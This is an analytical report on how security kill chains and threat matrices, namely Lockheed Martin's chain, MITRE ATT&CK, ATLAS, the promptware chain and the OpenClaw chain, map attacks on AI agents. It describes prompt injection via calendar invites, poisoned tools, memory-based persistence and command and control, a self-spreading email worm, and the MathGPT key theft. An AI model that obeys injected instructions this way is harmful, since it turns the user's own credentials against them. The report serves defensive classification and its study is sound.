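# Kill-chain taxonomies for AI agents: how they map attack stages to techniques

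## What are a kill chain, a threat matrix and an AI agent?

A kill chain models an attack as a series of stages to show defenders where they can stop it. A threat matrix is a table in which each column represents a goal an attacker may have, such as stealing passwords, and the entries in the column are known ways of reaching it. Both were developed in the early 2010s to defend company and government computer networks. Security researchers are now adapting them to AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, files, code and the web. This report covers only attacks on agents, not attacks that people use agents to carry out.

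### The parts of an agent

An AI agent runs a language model in a loop. The model generates a request to use a tool, and the software around the model carries out the request and returns the result as more text. The model then uses that text to generate its next request. The loop continues until the task ends or the user steps in.

Five parts of an AI agent matter to an attacker. The model takes in text and produces more text. Its context window is the text it works from at each step: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far and anything the tools have returned. The tools are functions the model can call. Memory is text that the application saves and puts back into the context window in later sessions. Credentials are the logins and permissions the tools use. They are very often the user's own, so a message the agent sends looks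 to its recipient like a message from the user.

An attack that researchers demonstrated on Google's assistant shows how the parts work together. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), an essay for the legal site Lawfare, recounts it. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions to the assistant in its title. When the victim later asks about upcoming meetings, the assistant fetches the calendar, and the title enters the context window along with everything else. The assistant then opens the video application Zoom and streams live video of the victim.

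A calendar entry can have this power because of how language models take in text, according to Schneier and colleagues. A system prompt, a user's email and a web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and nothing in the architecture separates instructions from information. The essay also claims that the model processes a planted instruction with the same authority as a system command. That is probably too strong, since developers train models to refuse some requests and put filters in front of them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the essay and its namesake, makes the more careful claim that models cannot *reliably* distinguish a trusted party's instructions from untrusted data. Even this weaker claim is serious, because an attacker who can send a thousand invitations needs only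 one of them to work.

Prompt injection means getting attacker-written instructions into the input a model reads. It is direct when the attacker types the instructions to the model, and indirect when the application retrieves them in content such as a web page, an email or the calendar invitation above. In indirect injection, the user is the victim, and a single malicious page can reach every user whose application retrieves it. Researchers have also hidden instructions in images and audio.

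The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from, say, a web form runs as a database command. Both attacks work because a system fails to separate instructions from data, but Brodt and colleagues think the analogy is misleading about the consequences. SQL injection mostly endangers the database, while prompt injection endangers whatever the agent's tools and permissions reach, which may include a mailbox, a crypto wallet or a command line. The outcome of a prompt injection can also vary from one run to the next.

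A jailbreak is input that makes a model do what its developers trained or instructed it to refuse. It is different from a prompt injection, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. According to Brodt and colleagues, an injection has succeeded once the attacker's text is in the context window, and the attacker then needs a jailbreak if the model would otherwise refuse the request. A single piece of text often does both. Some attacks need no jailbreak. For example, an agent that routinely sends email for its user has no obvious reason to refuse to send another message.

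### The Lockheed Martin kill chain

"Kill chain" is a military term. United States targeting doctrine divides an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), called a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three analysts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, adapted the idea for defenders, who look for a step of the attack to interrupt. They were writing about advanced persistent threats, which are well-funded intruders who spend years trying to get into the same organisations. They objected that ordinary incident response began only after the break-in and assumed that a fixable flaw had caused it. They proposed studying an intrusion as a progression through seven phases instead.

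1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: the attacker combines an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) with a remote access trojan (a program that gives an outsider control of the machine) in one deliverable package, often a PDF or an Office document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target. Between 2004 and 2010 Lockheed Martin's own response team most often saw it arrive by email attachment, website or USB stick.
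4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, by way of a software flaw, a feature that starts code automatically, or a user who falls for a trick.
5. Installation: the trojan or another back door settles on the machine, so that the attacker keeps access.
6. Command and control: the machine contacts a server that belongs to the attacker, who can now operate it by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do. Usually that means copying data out; it can also mean corrupting data, or using the machine as a stepping stone to others.

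Hutchins and colleagues' central claim is that the attacker must get through all of these phases, while "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". They conclude that such intruders have no inherent advantage, contrary to the common saying in security that an attacker has to succeed only once and a defender every time.

To make the model useful they set the seven phases against six kinds of defensive action from American military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. Each cell of the resulting table holds a tool. Against exploitation, for example, an intrusion detection system on the machine can detect the exploit, a software patch can deny it, and a memory protection called data execution prevention can disrupt it once it starts. Empty cells are gaps, and a security team can decide which to spend money on. (The "destroy" column is empty from top to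 bottom, which is perhaps as well for a private company.)

The order of the phases also helps defenders reconstruct an attack. If a defender notices an intruder at phase six, phases one to five have already succeeded, and the defender should find out how. Much of the paper is about this reconstruction, because an intruder who returns will probably reuse something. One example in the paper covers three attempts from one campaign over seven months. In December the defenders detected the weaponized file and blocked its delivery, and while analysing it they discovered a previously unknown exploit. In March the attacker returned with the same exploit but new packaging and a new delivery route, and the earlier defences at those phases no longer worked. By June the defenders had detections and mitigations in place at every phase from weaponization to command and control. All three attempts failed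 because at least one mitigation was in place each time.

The second inference goes from earlier stages to later ones. If the defender stops an attacker at delivery, the attacker never reaches installation. A new exploit is therefore little use to an attacker who still sends it from last year's mail server, because the defender can recognize the server and block delivery.

The paper's central claim, that one mitigation is enough to stop an attempt, holds only if the attempt depends on the phase where the mitigation sits. The paper's own definitions allow for exceptions. Compromised machines "typically" have to call home, and the malware of these particular intruders "especially" needs a human operator, so malware that acts alone could skip phase six. Breaking the chain also leaves the attacker free to try again, which is why Hutchins and colleagues want defences at as many phases as possible.

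### How ATT&CK is built

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, took a different approach and listed what intruders do. Its researchers started ATT&CK in 2013 for an internal project in which one team imitated known intruders on a live section of MITRE's network and another tried to catch them. Both teams needed the same vocabulary. The first version covered only Windows networks. It had 96 techniques under 9 tactics when MITRE released it publicly in May 2015, according to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018).

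It has grown a good deal since. Version 20, dated October 13, 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks, with separate matrices for mobile devices and industrial control systems (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). It also adds the case of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. MITRE maintains a separate matrix, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.

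ATT&CK describes behaviour at four levels, and the running example in MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* is the theft of passwords.

- A tactic is the attacker's reason for doing something. Here it is credential access: the attacker wants logins.
- A technique is a way of getting there, such as dumping the credentials that an operating system keeps.
- A sub-technique is a narrower version of the technique. The attacker might take the credentials from one particular protected store in Windows.
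- A procedure is what a specific intruder did in a specific case: they used the scripting tool PowerShell to inject code into the Windows process that handles logins, and read the passwords from its memory.

A procedure can therefore combine several techniques instead of being a subdivision of one. The one in the example involves PowerShell, process injection and credential dumping, which are separate entries in the catalogue. Anyone who maps a real attack onto ATT&CK has to split the procedure into those entries first.

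Procedures also provide the catalogue's evidence. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), the catalogue page for that technique, gives examples including the Sandworm group, which changed internet security settings during the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electric power system, and a group called Agrius, which used a publicly available driver to help stop security software. MITRE takes most of its material from public incident reports and threat intelligence. It adds some published research on new techniques if they resemble what intruders already do, on the grounds that intruders tend to adopt such techniques quickly. Most techniques in ATT&CK have therefore been used in real attacks, which gives the entries some credibility. But because the catalogue depends on public reporting, it is likely to omit attacks that nobody notices or discloses.

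The tactics are the columns of the matrix. MITRE displays the enterprise tactics in the following order.

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning later operations |
| Resource Development | Set up resources to support operations |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
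| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Stealth | Hide, and make actions look like normal behaviour |
| Defense Impairment | Break security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn about the environment |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the environment |
| Collection | Gather data that serves the attacker's goal |
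| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems in order to control them |
| Exfiltration | Steal data |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April explain that version 19 split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Older texts therefore have fourteen tactics, and a 2025 paper that files something under "Defense Evasion" uses a column that has since been removed.

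One technique can appear in several columns. Strom and colleagues call the tactics "tags", which a technique receives according to what an attacker can achieve with it. For example, an intruder can schedule a task on a computer to keep a foothold (persistence), and some forms of this technique also give the intruder higher permissions (privilege escalation). Tags allow for this overlap easily, but it would be awkward in a strict sequence of stages because the same act would have to happen at two different points.

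### A sequence or a filing system

The columns in the table above are easy to mistake for steps in a timeline, because they run from reconnaissance to damage. MITRE's own wording encourages this reading. Strom and colleagues describe ATT&CK as reflecting "the various phases of an adversary's attack lifecycle", and the data format MITRE uses to publish the catalogue stores a technique's tactics in a field named "kill_chain_phases".

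Still, MITRE states that the tactics have no required order and that a single intrusion may not include all of them, because an attacker's goals change along the way. An intruder may look around the network on arrival, move to another machine, and look around again. According to MITRE's *Matrix Schema*, the technical documentation for the format, the order in which the tactics are stored determines their layout in the matrix.

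A kill chain is a claim that attacks must go through every one of its stages in order. A matrix is a system for classifying attackers' behaviour. An attack that skips a stage or takes the stages in a different order is therefore evidence against the chain, but not against a matrix. A matrix has a problem only if some behaviour fits in no column, or if two competent analysts keep putting the same behaviour in different places.

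The calendar attack ended with live video of the victim, even though, as Schneier and colleagues note, it involved no demonstrated reconnaissance and no command and control. This is evidence against treating all seven stages in their list as necessary. An analyst using a matrix can record the same attack by leaving those two columns blank.

A kill chain implies that a defender need only break one link to stop an attack, but a matrix does not. Suppose, for illustration, that a chain has seven stages and that the defences at each stop one attack in ten, independently of the other stages. If every attack has to pass all seven, a little under half get through (0.9 to the seventh power is about 0.48). If attackers can skip three of the stages, about two thirds get through. Even a perfect defence at a stage that attackers can skip stops only those who don't skip it. A matrix doesn't allow this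 kind of calculation. Blocking one technique leaves the attacker every other technique in the column, and blocking the whole column helps only against attacks that need that goal.

Many taxonomies for AI agents mix the kill chain and the threat matrix. The promptware kill chain of Brodt and colleagues has seven numbered stages, but six of the names are also ATT&CK tactics, and the seventh is the last phase of the Lockheed Martin chain. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time. This is realistic, but it means they can't offer the general guarantee that Hutchins and colleagues did, and their advice to break the chain at a later step works only against attacks that depend on that step.

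## How does MITRE ATLAS sort attacks on agents into tactics and techniques?

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. It has the same structure as ATT&CK, and MITRE publishes it as a public data file. Release 2026.07 lists 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations, which are measures a defender can take (MITRE, 2026). ATT&CK's enterprise matrix has more than twice as many techniques and divides them much more finely.

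Agents were a late addition to ATLAS. Its oldest case studies are mostly about fooling classifiers. In 2019, for example, researchers at Skylight Cyber found a string that could get a malicious file past Cylance's AI malware detector when appended to the file. Many of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques now cover agents along with other kinds of AI, but only 27 apply to agents alone.

### Fourteen tactics from ATT&CK and two new ones

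Fourteen of the tactics link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. MITRE wrote the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, for AI. AI Model Access means gaining some form of access to the model, from a full copy of its internals to ordinary use of a product that contains it. AI Attack Staging means preparing an attack on a particular model, for instance by training a substitute model to practise on. Attackers can do some of this preparation offline, where defenders have little chance of stopping them.

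The file gives the date on which MITRE created each tactic's entry.

| Entry created | Tactics |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | AI Model Access, AI Attack Staging |
| January 2022 | Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Defense Evasion, Discovery, Collection, Exfiltration, Impact |
| October 2023 | Privilege Escalation, Credential Access |
| April 2024 | Command and Control |
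| October 2025 | Lateral Movement |

MITRE's release note *October 2021* (2021) also lists 16 tactics in ATLAS, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK, which had 14 enterprise tactics at the time. So MITRE seems to have imported them all, dropped four, and restored those four between 2023 and 2025, rather than adding ATT&CK's tactics gradually.

The four tactics are Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Command and Control, and Lateral Movement. They are of little use to an attacker who wants to fool an image classifier, which usually has no passwords or permissions worth taking, but an agent with a mailbox and a command line has both. MITRE created its entries for Privilege Escalation and Credential Access on the same day in October 2023 as those for prompt injection, jailbreaks and the misuse of an agent's tools, so it probably brought those two tactics back because of language models.

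ATLAS draws less on ATT&CK for its techniques than for its tactics. Only 28 of the 101 techniques link to an ATT&CK technique, and those are mostly ordinary methods of breaking into a network, such as phishing or using stolen accounts.

ATLAS's Defense Evasion tactic no longer matches the ATT&CK tactic it was borrowed from. It links to the ATT&CK identifier TA0005, but ATT&CK split that tactic in April 2026, and the identifier now belongs to Stealth alone, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). Hiding a prompt in white text on a white page is stealth, while switching off an agent's confirmation step impairs a defence. ATLAS still has one tactic for both, so a security team that uses ATLAS and ATT&CK together has to translate between them.

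### One entry, field by field

The ATLAS entry "AI Agent Tool Poisoning" covers tools that appear useful, and may be, but also do what an attacker wants. Agents often use tools that strangers have published on public registries. Many of these are servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. The entry's main fields are as follows.

- Identifier: AML.T0110. Sub-techniques add three more digits, as in AML.T0110.001.
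- Description: a definition of the technique, with links to related entries and some guidance on what doesn't count.
- Platforms: Agentic AI. The other possible values are Predictive AI (classifiers and the like), Generative AI, and Enterprise, which covers ordinary computer systems.
- Maturity: Realized, the highest of three levels of evidence.
- Dates: MITRE created the entry on March 30, 2026 and last modified it on July 31, when it also created the three sub-techniques.

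The sub-techniques correspond to three places where an attacker can poison a tool. The first is the tool's definition, the text that tells the model what the tool is for and how to call it. The agent may receive a longer version of this text than the user sees, so the user can miss malicious instructions in it. The definitions of all connected tools may also be in the context window together, so one tool's definition can change how the agent uses another, trusted tool, even if the agent never calls the poisoned one. MITRE calls this "tool shadowing".

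An attacker can also poison the implementation, the code that runs when the agent calls the tool. MITRE's example is an email tool that sends the user's message and silently adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. The model only asks the tool to send an email and follows no malicious instruction. Finally, the attacker can poison the runtime response, the text that the tool returns to the model after a call.

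The tool poisoning entry does not name a tactic, but its description fits Persistence best because a connected tool can influence the agent for as long as it stays connected. Tool poisoning also leads to other tactics. MITRE notes that it often enables prompt injection and the theft of data through tools.

The entry also lists no mitigations, but several of the 37 fit, some sub-techniques better than others. Guardrails, which are filters placed around a model, might catch a malicious instruction in a tool's definition or response. They would probably miss the email tool's extra recipient if the tool adds it after the agent's request has passed every check. Code signing, which lets a user verify who published software and that it hasn't been altered since, helps if an attacker has tampered with an honest developer's tool, but not if the developer is the attacker. Limiting what the tool can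 reach helps to some extent against all three sub-techniques, though an email tool must still be able to send email.

Filtering the catalogue by platform for Agentic AI leaves out some techniques that are relevant to agents. Two examples are Drive-by Compromise, which includes an agent reading a web page that contains a prompt injection, and Escape to Host, which includes getting an agent to run its tools outside its sandbox. MITRE files both under Enterprise only. The sub-technique for using stolen session cookies is labelled only Predictive AI, which looks like a mistake because its description is largely about chat histories and agent control panels.

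### What counts as evidence

MITRE introduced the maturity field in September 2025 to record "the level of evidence behind the technique's use". Cunningham (2026), a MITRE researcher, reports that users can now filter the catalogue by it. The lowest level, Feasible, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. MITRE's use of the other two levels suggests that Demonstrated requires someone to have carried out the attack on a realistic system, usually as a test, and that Realized requires an attacker to have used it for real.

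The sub-techniques of tool poisoning cover all three levels. MITRE rates poisoned implementations as Realized and cites a report by the security company Koi on a malicious MCP server that stole users' emails. It rates poisoned definitions as Demonstrated and cites a warning from the research firm Invariant Labs. It rates poisoned runtime responses as only Feasible and cites the MCP specification and general security guidance, but no attack.

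The parent technique, AI Agent Tool Poisoning, is marked Realized even though only one of its three sub-techniques is. Throughout the file, a technique's level is never lower than that of any of its sub-techniques. The sub-techniques' levels are therefore more useful for setting priorities, because the parent's level could easily give the impression that attackers are using all three.

Of the 101 techniques, 45 are Realized, 51 Demonstrated and 5 Feasible. Of the 27 entries that apply only to agents, sub-techniques included, 8 are Realized, 16 Demonstrated and 3 Feasible. Five of the eight Realized entries concern poisoned tools: publishing such a tool, getting it into the victim's supply chain, having the victim use it, tool poisoning in general, and poisoned code in particular. A single malicious email tool could justify all five. The other three are stealing data through an agent's tools,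 destroying data through them, and launching the attacker's own agent on the victim's systems. In the last of these, the attacker uses an agent rather than attacking one.

MITRE rates direct prompt injection as Realized but indirect prompt injection as only Demonstrated. Attackers may still have used the indirect kind, because the levels reflect only the evidence MITRE has collected and filed, and they can be wrong. For example, MITRE marks phishing with deepfakes (AI-generated voices and video) as Feasible, although the entry's own references include a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The labels are more reliable as a lower bound, since a technique marked Realized has probably been used in a real attack.

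### Where to file a malicious instruction

ATLAS has several entries for attacks in which the model receives the same input. For example, an attacker might want an agent to read a sentence telling it to forward its user's email. MITRE classifies these cases mostly by who controls the sentence's source.

| Where the sentence is | ATLAS entry | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| In the definition of a malicious tool | Tool poisoning: Definition and Instructions (AML.T0110.000) | Demonstrated |
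| In a result that a malicious tool has deliberately altered | Tool poisoning: Runtime Response (AML.T0110.002) | Feasible |
| In a document or database that an honest tool retrieves | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | Feasible |
| In an email or support ticket sent to the victim | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Demonstrated |
| On the attacker's own website | Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) | Demonstrated |

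The entries overlap. If an attacker submits a support ticket containing a malicious instruction and a legitimate tool later retrieves it, both AML.T0099 and AML.T0093 may apply. Once the model reads the instruction, the attack also involves indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001).

The distinctions are useful because the defences differ. A company can inspect a tool before connecting it, but it can't inspect every email that strangers will send. The distinctions also affect how MITRE rates the evidence for an attack. RAG Poisoning, which MITRE rates as Demonstrated, means planting false or malicious content in documents that an application searches. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up documents and putting them into the context window.) MITRE rates much the same act as Feasible when the documents reach the model through an agent's tool. The second attack seems unlikely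 to be so much less proven than the first.

Overlaps like these can lead two analysts to classify the same attack differently. MITRE appears to have had this problem in mind on July 31, 2026, when it added or clarified passages that distinguish tool poisoning from poisoned data. The revisions should help analysts who read the descriptions, but those who go by the names alone could still confuse "AI Agent Tool Poisoning" with "AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning".

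As in ATT&CK, a technique can serve several tactics, and the entry for jailbreaks (AML.T0054) links to three. An attacker may jailbreak a model for Defense Evasion, to get past its guardrails and make it reveal information or produce harmful content; for Privilege Escalation, to call tools for their own purposes; or for Command and Control, to use the jailbroken agent as a channel for sending further orders. Because the act is the same each time, an analyst can't identify the tactic from a log of the jailbreak alone and needs to know what the attacker did next.

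The first of these uses stretches the tactic's definition. MITRE describes Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by "AI-enabled security software" such as malware detectors, which suits an attack on a classifier. The technique now covers language models too, but the tactic's description hasn't been updated to reflect this. A model's guardrails are a different kind of defence, and getting past them is not quite the same as avoiding detection.

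### How agents entered the catalogue

The oldest agent-only entry, AI Agent Tool Invocation, dates from October 2023. It covers attackers who get an agent to use its tools on their behalf. MITRE's current description includes agents that open other applications through special links, much as Google's assistant opened Zoom in response to the calendar invitation in the previous section.

MITRE added no other agent-only entry until September 30, 2025, when it added a batch developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents and has its own AI Agents Attack Matrix. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from another security vendor, Vectra AI, counts 14 new techniques. MITRE's file has seven techniques and seven sub-techniques with that date, so the count matches if it includes both.

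The seven techniques correspond closely to the parts of an agent:

- AI Agent Context Poisoning plants instructions in the agent's memory or in a long conversation.
- Modify AI Agent Configuration changes the files that set the agent's instructions, tools and safety settings, and so can affect every agent that shares them.
- Discover AI Agent Configuration finds out which tools and data an agent has and what sets it off, sometimes just by asking it.
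- Credentials from AI Agent Configuration takes the logins that developers have left in those files.
- RAG Credential Harvesting uses the model to search for passwords in internal documents.
- Data from AI Services collects information through the agent, which may have access to data that its users don't.
- Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation sends data out through a tool with a legitimate use, such as email.

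A month later, on October 29, MITRE created six mitigations, all at least partly for agents. They cover permissions for agents that serve one user, for agents with special privileges, and for shared tools. They also cover human approval of actions, limits on tool use once untrusted text is in the context window, and the protection of memory.

Lateral Movement returned the same week, with an entry dated October 27. MITRE explains that agents may be valuable targets because they "commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts". Several entries with the same date describe standard network intrusion methods, such as extracting passwords from an operating system and using stolen access tokens. An attacker may therefore start on an ordinary computer and reach an agent without writing a prompt. In November, MITRE added more attacks that work through the agent itself, including web pages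 that bait it into clicking and the use of its tools to destroy data.

MITRE has added 33 techniques and sub-techniques in 2026. Of these, 13 apply only to agents, making up almost half of all the agent-only entries in the catalogue. January's additions included agents as command-and-control channels. In March, MITRE added tool poisoning, attacks that waste an agent's computing budget, and the "rug pull", in which a developer publishes a harmless tool, waits for people to adopt it, and then issues a malicious update. A good part of the 2026 additions concerns where an agent's components come from, which was a much smaller part of the 2025 batch. A later section covers the problems that such frequent revision causes for the catalogue's users.

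The totals have grown as follows, according to MITRE's release notes for 2021 and 2025 and a count of the entries in the 2026 file.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 (2.2.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | not given |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 |
| July 2026 (2026.07) | 16 | 101 | 77 | 37 |

These figures are reliable only for the general trend. The 2026 file contains 73 techniques created by September 30, 2025, but that month's release note gives 66, perhaps because it left out Zenity's seven. Vectra AI gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0 in November 2025, which is plausible, since 82 techniques in the 2026 file date from November 5 or earlier and MITRE may have merged or withdrawn a couple since. Some of the growth also comes from dividing existing techniques more finely. When MITRE split tool poisoning into three,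 it added three entries for attacks that were already in the catalogue.

### A case study, step by step

ATLAS also contains case studies, 15 in the October 2021 release and 33 by September 2025. MITRE records an actor, a target and a date for each, and classes it as an "Incident" or an "Exercise". Exercises are tests and demonstrations by researchers. Twelve of the first eighteen case studies are exercises, so ATLAS relies on researchers' own attacks much more than ATT&CK does. Not all the incidents involve criminals, either. In one, outside researchers got into a private code repository at the facial recognition company Clearview AI because a misconfiguration let anyone register an account.

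The attack on MathGPT in January 2023 is an early example of an attack on a language model with a tool. MathGPT was a public web application that answered mathematical questions. GPT-3 was bad at exact arithmetic, so the application had it turn each question into Python code, ran the code, and showed the user the result. MathGPT was a very simple agent, if it was one at all, because it had one tool and hardly any loop. But the attack used text to cause an action, which is the step that matters in later attacks on agents.

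The attacker, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp, tried several ways to override the application's instructions and reported his findings to the people responsible for it. The table below applies ATLAS's definitions to MITRE's description of the case.

| What happened | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Stumpp used the public application, which gave him indirect access to GPT-3 | AI Model Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047) |
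| He entered instructions in place of a mathematical question | Initial Access | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct (AML.T0051.000) |
| GPT-3 produced code to his specification and the application ran it | Execution | Command and Scripting Interpreter (AML.T0050) |
| He gained access to the host system's environment variables (settings available to running programs) and the application's GPT-3 key | Credential Access | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055) |
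| He carried out a denial-of-service attack on the application | Impact | Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) |

MITRE adds that the attacker could have used up the application's budget for GPT-3 queries. That would have been Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034), but he didn't do it, so it doesn't belong in a table of the steps he carried out.

The attack used five of the 16 tactics. Stumpp didn't need persistence, because he could return to the public website at any time, or lateral movement, because what he found was already on the machine that ran the code. The steps in the first three rows had to happen in that order, but the last two could have happened in either order, since getting the key and disrupting the service didn't depend on each other.

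The teams behind MathGPT and Streamlit, the platform that hosted it, responded by filtering certain prompts and replacing the key. The filter makes the injection harder, at least for prompts like the ones Stumpp used, and the new key makes the stolen one useless. However, the application still runs code that a stranger can influence. Among ATLAS's current mitigations, Segmentation of AI Agent Components (AML.M0032) comes closest to addressing this, because it would have the code run in a sandbox with limited resources and network access. If the sandbox also held no keys, a successful injection would have given Stumpp little beyond the ability to run calculations.

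## Which stages do the kill chains written for agents use, and why do they differ?

ATLAS groups attacks on agents by goal but doesn't specify their order. Several research groups and NVIDIA have proposed orders, but no two use the same stages. The chains differ mainly because their creators made different choices about where an attack begins, whether the attacker's target is the model or the computer it works on, and how many products one chain should cover.

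### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues use "promptware" to mean any text, image or audio input that an attacker gives a language model application to misuse the application's permissions. They regard it as a kind of malware. Their kill chain has seven stages.

1. Initial access: the attacker's instructions enter the context window through direct or indirect prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse.
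3. Reconnaissance: the injected prompt has the model work out which files, tools, databases and other agents it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions outlast the exchange in which the model first read them.
5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from a source the attacker can edit.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications, devices or users.
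7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they came for, such as data, money or the ability to run code.

Reconnaissance comes first in the Lockheed Martin chain, where it means the attacker's own research. Brodt and colleagues use the term for research that the injected prompt has the model do, which can start only once the prompt is in the model's context window. For example, an attacker may plant instructions on a web page without knowing whether the agents that read it will have a command line or only a mailbox. The instructions can tell the model to check what is available and choose the next step accordingly. If the attacker wrote the prompt for one known application, the next steps are already fixed and the attack skips this stage.

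In their essay for Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues also put reconnaissance after jailbreaking, but the case for that order is weaker. Agents will sometimes describe their tools to anyone who asks, as MITRE notes in ATLAS, so the jailbreak may come later or not at all.

Persistence comes in two forms. In the retrieval-dependent form, the attacker's instructions sit in an email, document or calendar entry until the application retrieves that item again. Their effect fades as newer material pushes the item down the search results. In the retrieval-independent form, the instructions get into the application's memory, which it adds to every conversation. In 2024, a researcher demonstrated this with a document that led ChatGPT to save the attacker's text as a memory when the user asked for a summary.

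The retrieval-dependent form of persistence doesn't fit the order of the stages very well. Morris II, a worm that researchers built in 2024, spreads through email assistants. The victim's mail system stores the malicious email. When the victim later asks the assistant to draft a message, the assistant searches old emails and copies the malicious instructions into the draft, which goes to the next victim. Brodt and colleagues count the stored email as persistence, their fourth stage, but the email is in the mailbox before the model reads it, and they count that reading as the first stage.

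Command and control requires persistence because the agent will check for new commands only if an earlier instruction to do so is still in place. The application must also be able to fetch content from the internet. In the ChatGPT ZombAI demonstration of October 2024, the attacker planted a memory that made ChatGPT repeatedly check GitHub for new commands.

The persistence doesn't have to last long, however. Brodt and colleagues define persistence as a foothold across sessions, yet they also say that Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, achieved command and control even though it lasted for only one session, during which Copilot kept fetching new prompts from the attacker's server. Command and control seems to require that the instruction survive long enough for the agent to fetch more than once.

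Most stages of the chain are optional, according to the paper that proposes it. Some attacks don't need a jailbreak, and an attacker needs persistence only for command and control. Lateral movement makes the damage wider or more severe, but an attacker can do damage without it. Only initial access and actions on objective are part of every completed attack.

A single prompt can also contain the instructions for several stages. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) breaks injections into components, such as the disguise and the payload, and matches them to the promptware stages, which it also treats as optional. The survey *SoK* (2026) leaves most of the stages out of its catalogue of prompt injections. It treats reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, and lateral movement as parts of an attack's lifecycle, and data theft as a goal. This is reasonable because those stages depend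 heavily on what the application lets an agent do, while the wording of the prompt matters most for getting past filters and refusals.

The first version of the paper had five stages. It left out reconnaissance and described command and control as the most advanced form of persistence. The second version made each a separate stage. Separating command and control from persistence is an improvement because an analyst can now record that an attacker's instructions survived without implying that the attacker could still change them.

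### The OpenClaw chain and context manipulation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework that people run on their own computers. It connects a language model to the command line, files, a browser and about fifteen messaging platforms. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories about OpenClaw and proposes a kill chain of six stages.

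1. Initial access: malicious content reaches one of the system's inputs, such as a chat message, a plugin or a configuration file.
2. Context manipulation: the attacker corrupts the text the model reasons from, so that its output serves the attacker.
3. Execution: the agent calls tools or runs commands that it otherwise wouldn't have.
4. Credential access: the attacker obtains logins or tokens that reach further than the agent's original permissions.
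5. Privilege escalation: the attacker uses those credentials, or weak rules about what the agent may run, to act with higher permissions.
6. Impact: the attacker achieves their goal on the user's machine or beyond it.

Five of these are ATT&CK tactics. Context manipulation is new, and Suwansathit and colleagues claim that traditional intrusion frameworks have no equivalent. They argue that the attacker can take control of the agent without running any code or breaking any rule. The part of OpenClaw that decides which commands may run receives an ordinary request from the agent and cannot detect that an attacker is behind it.

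The claim is a little strong. The exploitation phase of the Lockheed Martin chain already includes tricking a person into running something, and ATLAS lists prompt injection and context poisoning as techniques, though not as a tactic. The new part is that the attacker deceives software, which then acts with the user's permissions, often without anyone's approval.

Still, the extra stage fills a gap in the promptware chain, which has no stage for when an agent that needed no jailbreak starts working for the attacker. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that checks an agent's actions before they run, includes such a stage. Its four stages are injection, hijacking, execution and impact. It puts the check between hijacking and execution because nobody outside the model can observe the hijacking.

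The stages of the OpenClaw chain form one axis of a matrix. The other axis lists ten attack surfaces, which are the places where an attacker can interact with the product. The table below gives the stages at which Suwansathit and colleagues consider each surface exploitable.

| Attack surface | What it covers | Exploitable stages |
|---|---|---|
| Channel input interface | Messages from chat platforms and the checks on who sent them | Initial access, context manipulation |
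| Plugin and skill distribution | Add-ons and the instruction files that come with them | Initial access, context manipulation, impact |
| Agent context window | Everything the model reads during a session | Context manipulation, execution |
| Gateway WebSocket interface | The central connection through which OpenClaw's parts log in and pass requests | Execution, credential access, privilege escalation |
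| Tool dispatch interface | The step from the model's decision to the tool that carries it out | Execution, privilege escalation, impact |
| Exec policy engine | The rules on which commands may run on the user's machine | Privilege escalation, impact |
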